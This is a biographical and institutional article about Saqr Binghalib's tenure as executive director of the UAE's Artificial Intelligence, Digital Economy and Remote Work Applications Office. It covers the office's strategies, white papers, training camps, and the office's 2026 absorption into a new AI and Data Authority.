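# Saqr Binghalib and his career at the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office

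## What was the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office, and who ran it?

Saqr Binghalib is an Emirati government official. From August 2022 to August 2025, news reports and official documents gave his title as Executive Director of the Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office, or AI Office for short. This federal office of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) worked on AI, digital economy and remote work policy under Omar Sultan Al Olama, a minister of state. In June 2026, the government announced that a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority would take over the office's functions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

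### The minister and his portfolio

The office grew out of a ministerial post. In October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Prime Minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, announced in a tweet that Al Olama would become Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Al Olama was 27, according to Arabian Business's *UAE appoints first Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, and no other country had an AI minister. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* gives his previous job as Deputy Director of Future Development in the Prime Minister's Office, and he also managed the World Government Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai. He had a business degree from the American University of Dubai and, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, had helped develop the country's first AI strategy before his appointment. The government launched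 that strategy in the same month it made him minister, and he began by carrying it out.

Al Olama's brief widened in July 2020, when the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed, reorganised the federal government after the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The reorganisation merged about half of the federal authorities into other bodies and gave half of the government's service centres two years to become digital platforms. Sheikh Mohammed announced the changes in tweets that the UAE Cabinet reproduced in *President approves new structure of UAE Government*. He added the digital economy and "teleworking applications" to Al Olama's portfolio because, he said, work in medicine, education and trade was about to change dramatically and the UAE wanted to lead the change. Hamad Al Mansoori became head of digital government and Mohammed Al Kuwaiti head of cybersecurity, so the AI Office did not run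 the state's online services despite its broad title.

In February 2023, a cabinet reshuffle made Al Olama Director General of the Prime Minister's Office while he kept his ministerial duties, as the Dubai Media Office announced in *Mohammed bin Rashid announces cabinet reshuffle*. The AI Office sat inside the Prime Minister's Office, so he now headed the organisation that contained it as well as being the minister for AI. In December, Gulf Today (2023) reported his appointment as Director General of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office, which is part of the emirate's government, not the federal one. He also chaired the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and held a senior position at the Dubai Future Foundation. With that many posts, he presumably left much of the daily work to officials, though no published document describes how he divided it.

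### What the office had to do

The UAE Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office described its role on its website as shaping policies, strategies and regulations in those three fields. It also took responsibility for achieving the goals of two national plans, one for AI and one for the digital economy.

The older plan is the AI Strategy 2031, which the government published as the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Its text treats the summit of 2019 as still to come, which places the writing in 2018 or thereabouts. The overall aim is to make the UAE one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, and eight objectives serve it:

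- build a reputation as a destination for AI
- deploy AI in priority sectors, at first energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity
- develop a supportive business environment for AI companies
- adopt AI in government services
- attract and train people for the jobs that AI makes possible
- bring leading researchers to work with industry
- provide data and infrastructure for testing AI
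- ensure strong governance and effective regulation

Al Olama's foreword puts the possible gain at up to 335 billion dirhams, about $91 billion, in extra growth. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The strategy assumed that every industry would automate as far as the technology of the time allowed, and added up the extra output, an increase of 26 percent. The consultancy PwC had reached a similar figure, 353 billion dirhams by 2030, by projecting yearly productivity growth. Because the two methods measure different things, the strategy calls the similarity "almost a coincidence", and the match does little to confirm either figure.

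The strategy also contains the most concrete published list of the AI Office's tasks. The office was to broker partnerships, especially in education and governance, and to help other ministries use AI in their projects. It planned to survey the country's research capacity, as a first step towards a virtual national institute for AI, and to create an open library of research in English and Arabic. It was also working with UNESCO, the OECD and others on a round table about AI governance, and with France on the idea of an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

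Much of the office's other work was training. About 70 percent of working Emiratis had public-sector jobs, and the strategy cites an estimate that automation might affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. From late 2018 the office offered courses to civil servants who would become their departments' AI experts, and each had to complete a project related to their current job. The target was to train all senior leaders in AI, from directors-general up to ministers. The public could take free courses, and more than 5,000 residents learned the basics at a summer camp in 2018.

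The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council was formally responsible for supervising the strategy across the seven emirates. Al Olama chaired it by 2023 at the latest, so the minister whose office carried out the strategy also led the body that checked on its progress. This was efficient but made for weak scrutiny.

The second plan was the Digital Economy Strategy, which the Cabinet approved in April 2022. It aims to double the digital sector's share of the economy from 9.7 to 19.4 percent in ten years, a target that reports often round to 20 percent. Arab News' *UAE approves digital economy strategy to boost sector's contribution to GDP* (2022) gives both the rounded and exact targets. The UAE Government's *Digital economy strategy* (2024) gives the exact figures and lists more than 30 initiatives, aimed at six sectors and five new areas of growth. Official sources disagree on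 whether the percentage is a share of total gross domestic product (GDP), as on the strategy page, or of the non-oil economy, as in Al Olama's Cabinet profile. The difference is large in an oil-exporting country.

Progress was also hard to measure. A Council for Digital Economy, chaired by Al Olama, supported the strategy. At a meeting in autumn 2023, about a year and a half after the Cabinet had set a precise numerical target, the council's members were still discussing how to develop a method for measuring the digital economy and when to adopt it.

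Much of the practical work on skills was done by the National Programme for Artificial Intelligence and the National Programme for Coders, which trained programmers and attracted them to the country. Together the two programmes ran the UAE AI Camp, a recurring series of public courses. The office also met companies at CodersHQ, an initiative and venue of the coders' programme, where Al Olama signed an agreement with the technology company Core42 in October 2023 on training in AI and coding. That month he also announced a scheme for workers whose jobs AI would change. Those whose occupations AI would displace entirely were to retrain for other work, those whom AI would assist were to learn the tools, and those a year or two from retirement could choose to leave early.

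### Governing uses and not the technology

The office's governance work included a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, which focused on safety and privacy. Fast Company Middle East reported the charter's launch in *UAE launches AI charter to lead in artificial intelligence by 2031*. Two white papers, which both carry Binghalib's name, explain the office's reasoning at greater length.

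The first concerns the metaverse, connected virtual worlds in which people meet, work and trade through digital avatars. The UAE Government's *Responsible Metaverse Self-governance Framework* (2023) came out of a working group that the AI Office led for Agile Nations, a network of governments that cooperate on rules for new technology. Its members included Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The group sent a questionnaire to companies, governments and international agencies about gaps in existing law. The framework uses their replies to set out nine principles that companies should apply to themselves.

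| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Interoperability for access | Users can take their data, digital assets and identities from one platform to another |
| Privacy by design and default | Operators protect personal data at every stage and start from the strictest settings |
| Sustainability by design | Designers plan for energy efficiency from the beginning |
| Reciprocity | Users, developers and operators share resources and ideas to mutual benefit |
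| Transparency for trust | Platforms explain how they work, what data they collect and what rights users have |
| Fairness, equality and inclusiveness | Everyone has an equal opportunity to take part |
| Commitment to diversity | The virtual world reflects the diversity of the real one |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for what a system does, including any harm |
| Safety by design and beneficence | Platforms protect users, for example through age checks and moderation |

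These principles are not binding. The paper presents them as a first step while governments catch up with a technology that, by its estimate, might be five to ten years from full development. Beyond self-regulation, it calls for laws and enforcement to hold operators responsible. The contributors included Microsoft, Nokia and the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and OKX, so some of the companies that might one day have to follow the principles took part in the consultation behind them.

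The AI Office announced the paper on 10 October 2023. A day later, in an onstage interview at a Dubai conference on generative AI, the minister, Al Olama, gave his own opinion on regulation more bluntly. "You cannot govern AI," he told the CNN journalist Eleni Giokos, in a remark that appears on one of the office's news pages. He called the global discussion of AI governance a non-starter and said governments could govern the use cases instead. He added that fear should not dominate the debate and that rules on AI should fit the values of a country with residents of more than 200 nationalities.

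*Towards a Future of Responsible AI*, the AI Office's white paper of January 2025, argues more fully for the same conclusion. It records a round table at the World Governments Summit between ministers and officials from several countries and technology executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Yann LeCun of Meta. The delegates began by discussing many regulators' demand that users be able to ask an AI model why it gave a certain answer. Some of them explained why language models cannot properly meet this demand. A language model works a little like a chess player who ranks the possible moves and picks the best, but it chooses from some 30,000 words and parts of words. If a user asks for its reasons, it ranks words again and produces a plausible reply, which may not be the true cause of the first answer. Developers therefore could not comply with a law that required them to trace each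 output back to its source. The delegates thought rules on how AI is used were more practical, and saw open-source models as a partial remedy for the lack of transparency.

The same document weakens this argument. Delegates also insisted that people must be able to trace an AI system's decisions to the underlying data, because otherwise nobody can correct or dispute them. One delegate said the trial use of machine learning in criminal justice in the American Midwest was acceptable only with an audit trail. A government that regulates uses of AI, including its use in court cases, will still want explanations wherever the stakes are high, and in those cases it will face the technical problem that the approach was supposed to avoid.

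The delegates counted about 160 existing sets of ethical guidelines for AI and wanted a single global code, preferably under a body such as the United Nations. They feared that heavy regulation in some countries would only move developers to the places with the fewest rules. They also held that people had nothing to fear from AI because it coped poorly with the real world. That judgment was about the systems of the time, and newer models have made it outdated. The paper seldom attributes a view to a named delegate, and several of those present led companies that sell AI systems or the chips for them. The paper records a discussion and has no legal force, though the delegates' preference for regulating uses of AI matches what the minister had said in 2023.

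### The ranks below the minister

The last page of that white paper is the closest thing to an official staff list. It lists Binghalib first, as Executive Director, followed by Hasher Bin Dalmook as Head of Policy, David Toman as Senior Advisor, and Anthony Murphy and Mohammad Alsharid as Advisors. The metaverse paper lists three authors from the office, with Binghalib ahead of Marwan Al Serkal and Noora Al Malek. Al Serkal, whom the Singapore Conference on AI's *Marwan Alserkal* describes as a policymaker in the office, worked on the UAE's data privacy law, its AI ethics guidelines and the Digital Economy Strategy. The order of names in both papers suggests that Binghalib was the senior official below the minister, but the credits do not show who reported to whom.

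Abdelrahman Al Mahmoud held a similar title, Director of the AI Office rather than Executive Director. According to Khalifa University's *Dr. Abdelrahman Al Mahmoud*, he had earlier advised the office and headed its research and infrastructure work. He then led teams on secure machine learning and secure cloud computing at the Technology Innovation Institute before returning to the office as Director. He used that title in public in September 2025, during a visit to the United States that the office had organised for 50 Chief AI Officers from UAE government bodies, as Shabbir (2025) reported in *US-UAE Business Council Hosts UAE Chief AI Officers*. He is not on the staff list of January 2025.

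No organisation chart or decree defining the Executive Director's duties appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Al Mahmoud worked under Binghalib or alongside him. A statement by the "Director" of the AI Office is not evidence of anything Binghalib said or did.

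## What is known of Binghalib's career, and what post does he hold now?

Binghalib's only publicly known post is Executive Director of the AI Office. No biography, degree, earlier post or notice of his appointment has been found. His current post is also unknown, because the government named only the minister, Al Olama, when it announced who would run the office's successor.

His name is harder to trace because its English spelling varies. The Arabic صقر بن غالب means Saqr, son of Ghalib. The AI Office's news pages spell it Saqr Binghalib, Saqr binGhalib, Saqr bin Ghalib and once, presumably by mistake, Saqr bin Binghalib. Other men may well share the name, so a "Saqr bin Ghalib" in a graduation list or company register is not evidence about this official unless the source also mentions his title or office.

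### The dates of his tenure

The earliest known report of Binghalib as Executive Director is about a summer coding course for schoolchildren, which ran from 25 July to 2 August 2022. According to Edarabia's *UAE: Youth hone technical skills at virtual boot camp* (2022), reprinted from the newspaper Khaleej Times, he handed out certificates at the closing ceremony. The article mentioned his title in passing and did not suggest that he was new to the job. He was therefore appointed no later than August 2022, and may have started well before then.

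Binghalib's title covers the digital economy and remote work, which were added to Al Olama's portfolio only in July 2020, so he cannot have held it earlier. He must have acquired it in the two years before the coding course. He could have held a similar position while the office dealt with AI alone, but no known source confirms that or rules it out.

The evidence for 2023 is much better because it comes mostly from the office itself. The UAE Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office repeatedly called him Executive Director on its news pages from March to October of that year. Zawya, a business news site, also reported a statement he made as Executive Director when the office represented the UAE at a G20 working group in Lucknow, India. In January 2025 his name headed the staff list in the office's white paper on responsible AI.

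The latest known report, also from Zawya, covers the end of the seventh UAE AI Camp, which ran from mid-July to mid-August. The camps are yearly. The office held the fifth in the summer of 2023, and Middle East AI News' *Eighth UAE AI Camp opens next week* (2026) puts the eighth in August 2026, so the seventh took place in 2025. The report shows that Binghalib was still in the post in August 2025, at least three years after he first appeared in it, but it doesn't establish when, or whether, he left.

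Abdelrahman Al Mahmoud used the title Director in September 2025, a month after that camp, but one public appearance is not enough to conclude that he replaced Binghalib. The dates would fit a handover, but they would fit equally well if the office had a Director and an Executive Director at the same time, and the difference in titles somewhat favours the second explanation.

### The authority that took over the office's functions

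On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that he had approved the creation of the AI and Data Authority. Some English sources call it the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, among them Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), an analysis that the law firm published the next day. The new authority combines the functions of three bodies:

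- the AI Office
- the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA)
- the UAE Data Office, also known as the Emirates Data Office

The TDRA gives up its digital government work but remains the telecoms regulator. Morgan Lewis could not tell whether the TDRA would oversee the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices that collect and exchange data. The government had announced the Data Office, but according to the firm it never became fully operational.

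That failure left the UAE's 2021 Personal Data Protection Law incomplete. Five years later, the government had still not issued the detailed rules needed to make it workable, such as when a company may send personal data abroad or must report a breach. It had also not clearly given any body the job of supervising private companies. Morgan Lewis reported that the new authority was generally expected to finish the rules and enforce them, but was unsure whether this would happen quickly or whether AI and digital services would come first. The firm suggested copying the data protection commissioners of the country's two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, who already issue decisions and impose sanctions under separate laws.

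The authority reports directly to the Cabinet, whereas the AI Office sat inside the Prime Minister's Office. The Prime Minister also leads the Cabinet, so the new body is about as close to the centre of power as the old one. The larger change is in what it can require of other ministries. The AI Office's role was to help them with AI projects. According to the Dubai Media Office, the authority will set standards for data, AI and government services and ensure that federal bodies comply with them.

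Most of the AI Office's duties continue in recognisable form in the authority's mandate. The table compares the two. The authority's duties come from the official announcement, and the office's come from the strategy and the UAE Artificial Intelligence Office's description of the minister's responsibilities.

| Duty of the AI Office | Closest function of the AI and Data Authority |
|---|---|
| Carry out the AI Strategy 2031 | Develop and lead the national AI strategy |
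| Raise the digital economy's contribution to GDP | The same |
| Shape policies, strategies and regulations | Propose national policies, legislation and strategies |
| Help ministries use AI | Unify digital government around AI, and set standards for federal bodies |
| Train officials and the public | Build national capabilities in AI and digital transformation |
| Form partnerships with other countries and international bodies | Improve international coordination and build partnerships |
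| Promote remote work | None listed |

The omission of remote work is odd, because the AI Office had taken the subject seriously. In March 2023 it held a two-day forum in Dubai on remote work, education and healthcare, where Al Olama promised standards for things like lighting, desks and chairs to protect the health of people working from home. He worried that staff who worked from their beds or sofas would cost the government more in health insurance. Remote work does not appear among the authority's listed functions, and the announcement gives Al Olama's title simply as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The authority presumably took over remote work anyway, since the Dubai Media Office described it as taking on the functions of all three bodies. The government may have dropped remote work as a priority, or the press release may just have left it out.

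The authority also has large responsibilities that the AI Office never had. It will manage government data and ensure that federal bodies share it, run national data platforms, oversee the design of digital services for the public, and support cybersecurity and information security. Sheikh Mohammed gave responsibility for digital government to a different official in 2020 and transferred it to Al Olama six years later.

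The timing had much to do with agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* describes the preceding moves. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council, which reviews policies and the performance of federal bodies, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The Cabinet approved a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Then, a few days before announcing the authority, it gave every federal body 90 days to choose, design and begin implementing an AI service, and made ministers and department heads directly accountable for the results.

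Middle East AI News argued that a single authority would remove the fragmentation that holds such projects back. It cited research by the business school INSEAD and the technology group Yango, which found that scattered data and weak coordination between government bodies were among the five most persistent barriers to using AI in government. The argument is reasonable, but putting three bodies under one chairman does not by itself connect their databases, and one of the three had barely started work.

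### His position since June 2026

Sheikh Mohammed said that Al Olama would lead the authority, and his formal post is chairman. Somebody else normally manages the daily work of a public body this size. The TDRA, for instance, had a director-general in 2023, Majed Sultan Al Mesmar. The Dubai Media Office named nobody for an equivalent post at the new authority and did not mention what would happen to the AI Office's employees. Its announcement concerned the transfer of the AI Office's functions, which could happen without the office's executive director moving too.

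Binghalib may therefore have joined the authority, taken another job, or left the AI Office before any of this happened. The sources support that he was the office's Executive Director from August 2022 or earlier until August 2025 or later. Calling him the current Executive Director based on reports from 2025 would be a mistake, but calling him the former one would also go beyond the evidence, because no known source records his departure. A future report that calls him an "executive director" would also need to name the organisation, because the new authority could have executive directors of its own.

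It is also unclear whether or when the AI Office stopped using its old name. On 1 June 2026, two weeks before the announcement, a profile of Al Olama in Business Today still described his office as leading the AI and digital economy strategies. The old name was still in use after the announcement. In August 2026, Middle East AI News reported that the "Artificial Intelligence Office-led" National Programme for Artificial Intelligence would hold the eighth UAE AI Camp from 17 to 29 August, and it credited the AI Office as its source.

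The transfer may still have been incomplete two months after Sheikh Mohammed approved it. The office may equally have become a department of the authority and kept its name, or the staff who publicise the camp may have kept using the familiar name. The 2026 report is consistent with all three explanations, so it does not show that the government had delayed or abandoned the merger. It is even weaker evidence about Binghalib. He had spoken for the office when the previous year's camp closed, but the 2026 report was a short notice published before the camp opened and quoted no officials, so his absence from it means very little.

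## What did Binghalib do and say as executive director?

Binghalib's public work was mostly about teaching people to code and use AI, and finding companies and schools to help. He presented certificates, signed an agreement, represented the UAE at a G20 meeting and commented on many courses and workshops. He also took part in several events on responsible AI, but no known source records his own view on how dangerous AI is or how strictly governments should regulate it.

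Most of Binghalib's published words come from official news releases. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, wrote many of them, and other outlets reprinted them almost unchanged. The releases usually paraphrase officials, and press officers may have drafted even the direct quotations. They are good evidence of where he went and what message the AI Office wanted to give, but weaker evidence of what he thinks.

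### From a school coding course to the G20

Binghalib first appears as Executive Director at the 2022 summer course, the second that the company Alef Education had run with CodersHQ. More than 1,800 participants from schools across the country took three one-hour online lessons a day. The 30 who did best in an assessment on the fifth day then met programmers at CodersHQ and toured Dubai Future Labs, a robotics laboratory. Binghalib presented certificates alongside Alef's chief executive, Geoffrey Alphonso. Edarabia quoted Alphonso and the minister, Al Olama, but not Binghalib.

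He had a larger role in Lucknow, India, where the AI Office represented the UAE at a meeting of the G20's Digital Economy Working Group. The UAE isn't a G20 member and attended as a guest. Zawya's report of the meeting is undated, but the meeting was the group's first under India's presidency, which began in December 2022, so it most likely took place in early 2023.

Binghalib argued there that the UAE was already one of the world's more advanced digital states. It ranked 13th in the world, and first in its region, in the 2022 e-government development index. He also cited UAE Pass, a digital identity for logging in to government and private services. He said it gave access to more than 6,000 services from over 130 organisations. The UAE's Digital Economy Council heard a figure of more than 15,000 that autumn, though the services may have been counted differently. These were achievements of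 the government as a whole, not of the AI Office.

As further evidence, he said that more than 400 officials and experts in the UAE were versed in AI, and linked this to the UAE AI Camp and CodersHQ, which over 22,000 people had attended. This conflates two groups. Later in 2023, Al Olama used the figure of 400 for officials who had graduated from the government's AI programme. The 22,000 were mostly members of the public, many of them schoolchildren, who had attended a workshop or a course.

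Binghalib added that the Digital School, an Emirati initiative for online education abroad, had reached seven countries and more than 40,000 students. His office also told the meeting about the AI university in Abu Dhabi and plans for the Indian Institutes of Technology to open their first campus outside India in the UAE. This was a reasonable case for a country to make to larger economies, but it relied on rankings and attendance, which don't measure how many people later used what they had learned.

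### Workshops and partnerships in 2023

In the spring of 2023 Binghalib commented on several small events that the UAE Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office publicised. One introduced students to the metaverse and let them try Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset that adds digital images to the wearer's surroundings. He said partnerships with international technology companies would give people in the UAE experience of the latest devices, which they could then use in their own projects. At another event, participants learned to design objects in virtual reality and prepare them for printing. He made a similar comment about that event, saying that people who have tried new technology are more likely to adopt it successfully.

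In May more than 90 students graduated from a three-month AI course that Samsung ran with the National Programme for Coders. The course covered statistics, Python programming and the basics of machine learning. Binghalib called cooperation with the private sector pivotal to the national AI strategy.

In a more ambitious contest, which opened for entries around the start of June, The Digital School and CodersHQ asked programmers to build a tool that teachers could use to create lesson plans with ChatGPT. Entrants had to produce a complete plan on a subject such as the carbon cycle or the life cycle of frogs, then build a web application that could generate plans on request, and finally add a way to fine-tune the results. Binghalib described the contest as pioneering and said it would substantially advance teaching methods. In his published comments, he didn't mention the risk that a chatbot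 will put false statements into a lesson, although the organisers planned to judge the quality of the tools' output.

In October 2023, Binghalib signed a memorandum of understanding with Fran Garcia del Pozo, who ran an organisation called Generacion Code and was regional director of Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools. They signed it at CodersHQ during Gitex Global, a large technology fair in Dubai. The AI Office agreed to support Code.org's "Hour of Code" campaign in connection with UAE Codes Day, held every year on 29 October, and the two sides planned a coding workshop for students of different ages. Binghalib said the UAE wanted to develop Emirati and international talent and to connect leading institutions so they could share expertise.

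Code.org had already announced a partnership with the UAE Ministry of Education in February, and large local companies had also joined its network, so the memorandum added the AI Office to an existing effort. The announcement did not include a budget or a target for the number of students.

### The UAE AI Camp and its attendance figures

In his last known appearance as executive director, Binghalib spoke for the seventh UAE AI Camp in the summer of 2025. The month-long camp offered more than 70 sessions for everyone from small children to working programmers. Children experimented with robots that had sensors and cameras, while adults could learn about AI agents, cybersecurity or prompt writing. Binghalib said the camp combined theory with practice and prepared participants to contribute to "a smarter, more sustainable future". He also said it reflected the leadership's belief that investing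 in people is the best investment a nation can make.

Zawya reported that over 34,000 people had taken part since the camp's launch. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI Camp attracts 34,000 participants* gave that number as the attendance of the seventh edition alone, which is almost certainly a misreading. With about 70 sessions, that edition would have needed to average almost 500 people per session, even if nobody attended twice. Earlier totals are also consistent with 34,000 being a cumulative figure.

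| Time of the statement | Published total | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| After the third camp, 2021 | More than 15,000 | Three editions of the camp |
| Lucknow meeting, early 2023 | More than 22,000 | The camp and CodersHQ |
| Start of the fifth camp, summer 2023 | More than 22,000 | Earlier editions of the camp |
| End of the fifth camp, August 2023 | More than 30,000 | Five years of the camp |
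| End of the seventh camp, August 2025 | More than 34,000 | The camp since its launch |

The first total comes from Al Jundi's *National Programme for Artificial Intelligence concludes UAE AI CAMP 3.0*, which also put attendance at the third camp at 5,000. The two figures of 22,000 are hard to reconcile because Binghalib's count included CodersHQ, while the AI Office gave the same number a few months later for the camp alone. CodersHQ may have contributed very few people, or the office may have used one convenient figure for both.

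The later totals have a similar problem. They imply that about 8,000 people attended the fifth camp but only about 4,000 attended the sixth and seventh together, fewer than attended the third alone. Attendance may have collapsed, but it is at least as likely that the 30,000 included people from other programmes. Al Olama told G20 ministers in 2023 that more than 30,000 people had trained under several initiatives, including the National Programme for Coders and One Million Arab Coders. All these figures are rounded minimums from the organisers, who did not explain whether they counted repeat attendees more than once, so it is clear that the camp was large but not whether it was growing.

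### How he and the minister divided the work

The 2023 G20 meetings are the clearest example of how Binghalib and Al Olama shared public duties. Binghalib spoke at the working group, where officials prepare for the ministerial meeting, and Al Olama spoke at the ministerial meeting later in the year. They used much of the same material, including the 400 trained officials and the Digital School's seven countries and 40,000 students, so they were evidently working from a common brief.

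The minister, Al Olama, also had the more senior role at other events. At the coding course in 2022, Binghalib presented certificates and Al Olama gave the closing speech. At the World Governments Summit, Al Olama opened a forum on responsible AI and Binghalib moderated one of its sessions.

The agreements are harder to interpret. At the October 2023 fair, Al Olama signed with Kiril Evtimov, chief executive of the technology company Core42, while Binghalib signed with Code.org's partner. The Core42 agreement was also about training, so these signatures don't show that the minister dealt with business and Binghalib with education. Al Olama didn't sign only with chief executives either, since in June he had signed a memorandum with a senior vice-president of the computer company Dell. Three signatures are too few to establish a rule, and the choice may have depended on who was available that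 day.

Binghalib spoke for the AI Camp in 2025, as Al Olama had in 2021 and 2023. No source gives a reason for the change.

Al Olama took the most prominent roles himself, at least in 2023. In May he delivered the UAE's statement on technology and peacebuilding at a UN Security Council event, and in August the World Economic Forum chose him for the steering committee of its AI Governance Alliance. In Monocle's *Partnership*, a magazine feature produced with the AI Office, he answered all the questions about national policy and Binghalib did not appear.

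In these examples, the minister spoke for the country at the highest level, and Binghalib represented the office at meetings of officials, training events and some signings. Ministers and senior officials work this way in many governments. Ceremonies and speeches reveal little about who drafted policy, how much Binghalib could decide alone, or whether the two ever disagreed, and press offices have little reason to publicise such details.

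### Did he take a position on AI safety or regulation?

In mid-2023, while Binghalib was executive director, the AI Office held a session on national principles for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Policy specialists and companies including Microsoft, Meta, Huawei and the Emirati firm G42 discussed how to set rules for using the technology and what the government should do to make sure people used it responsibly.

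According to HiDubai Focus' *UAE AI Office holds session on principles of generative AI*, Binghalib said the aim was to encourage the growth of generative AI in line with the country's values and "universal ethical principles". He also wanted to align international companies' objectives and help them exchange knowledge. HiDubai Focus credited the text to WAM, and the AI Office published the same wording, so the two versions are effectively one source.

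This statement about governance is very general. Binghalib did not name the principles, say whether they should be binding, or mention a particular danger they were meant to prevent. Someone who wanted strict licensing of AI models and someone who wanted no new laws at all could both have endorsed it.

Binghalib moderated a session called "AI: Lifeline Or Landmine?" at the World Governments Summit's Building Responsible Artificial Intelligence Forum. His guest was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and they discussed the debate over AI's effect on society, according to HiDubai Focus' *Al Olama inaugurates Building Responsible Artificial Intelligence Forum at WGS*. The forum was probably part of the February 2024 summit, because LeCun and another forum speaker, Gary Kazantsev of Bloomberg, also took part in a round table there. The session is poor evidence of Binghalib's own position,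 because a good moderator will ask questions he doesn't agree with to draw out the guest.

The office's white paper on responsible AI came out of that round table. The summit's schedule, in World Governments Summit's *Prof. Eric Xing* (2024), gives the date as 14 February 2024. World Governments Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable* lists "Saqr Bin Ghalib" as a speaker, but in the white paper the UAE Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office named him only among its own staff, not among the delegates. Two company executives on the summit's list are also missing from the paper's list of delegates, so his omission may reflect a late change or an editing decision. He may also have attended as a host.

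In either case, the paper rarely links an opinion to a name, so readers can't tell what Binghalib argued for. The metaverse framework is somewhat better evidence. It names him as an author, which shows he was willing to put his name to voluntary principles for companies, backed by laws. But it was an official paper about virtual worlds, and it doesn't settle what he thinks about powerful AI systems.

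Al Olama was much more outspoken. In the Monocle feature he compared fears about AI with the Middle East's old resistance to the printing press. He said that calligraphers had worried about their jobs, religious scholars about corruption and rulers about losing power, and that the region had fallen behind as a result. He presented his own task as neutral, to make the most of AI's opportunities and minimize its problems. No known source records Binghalib making a similar argument. He helped carry out Al Olama's policies, but senior officials do this whether or not they agree with their minister.
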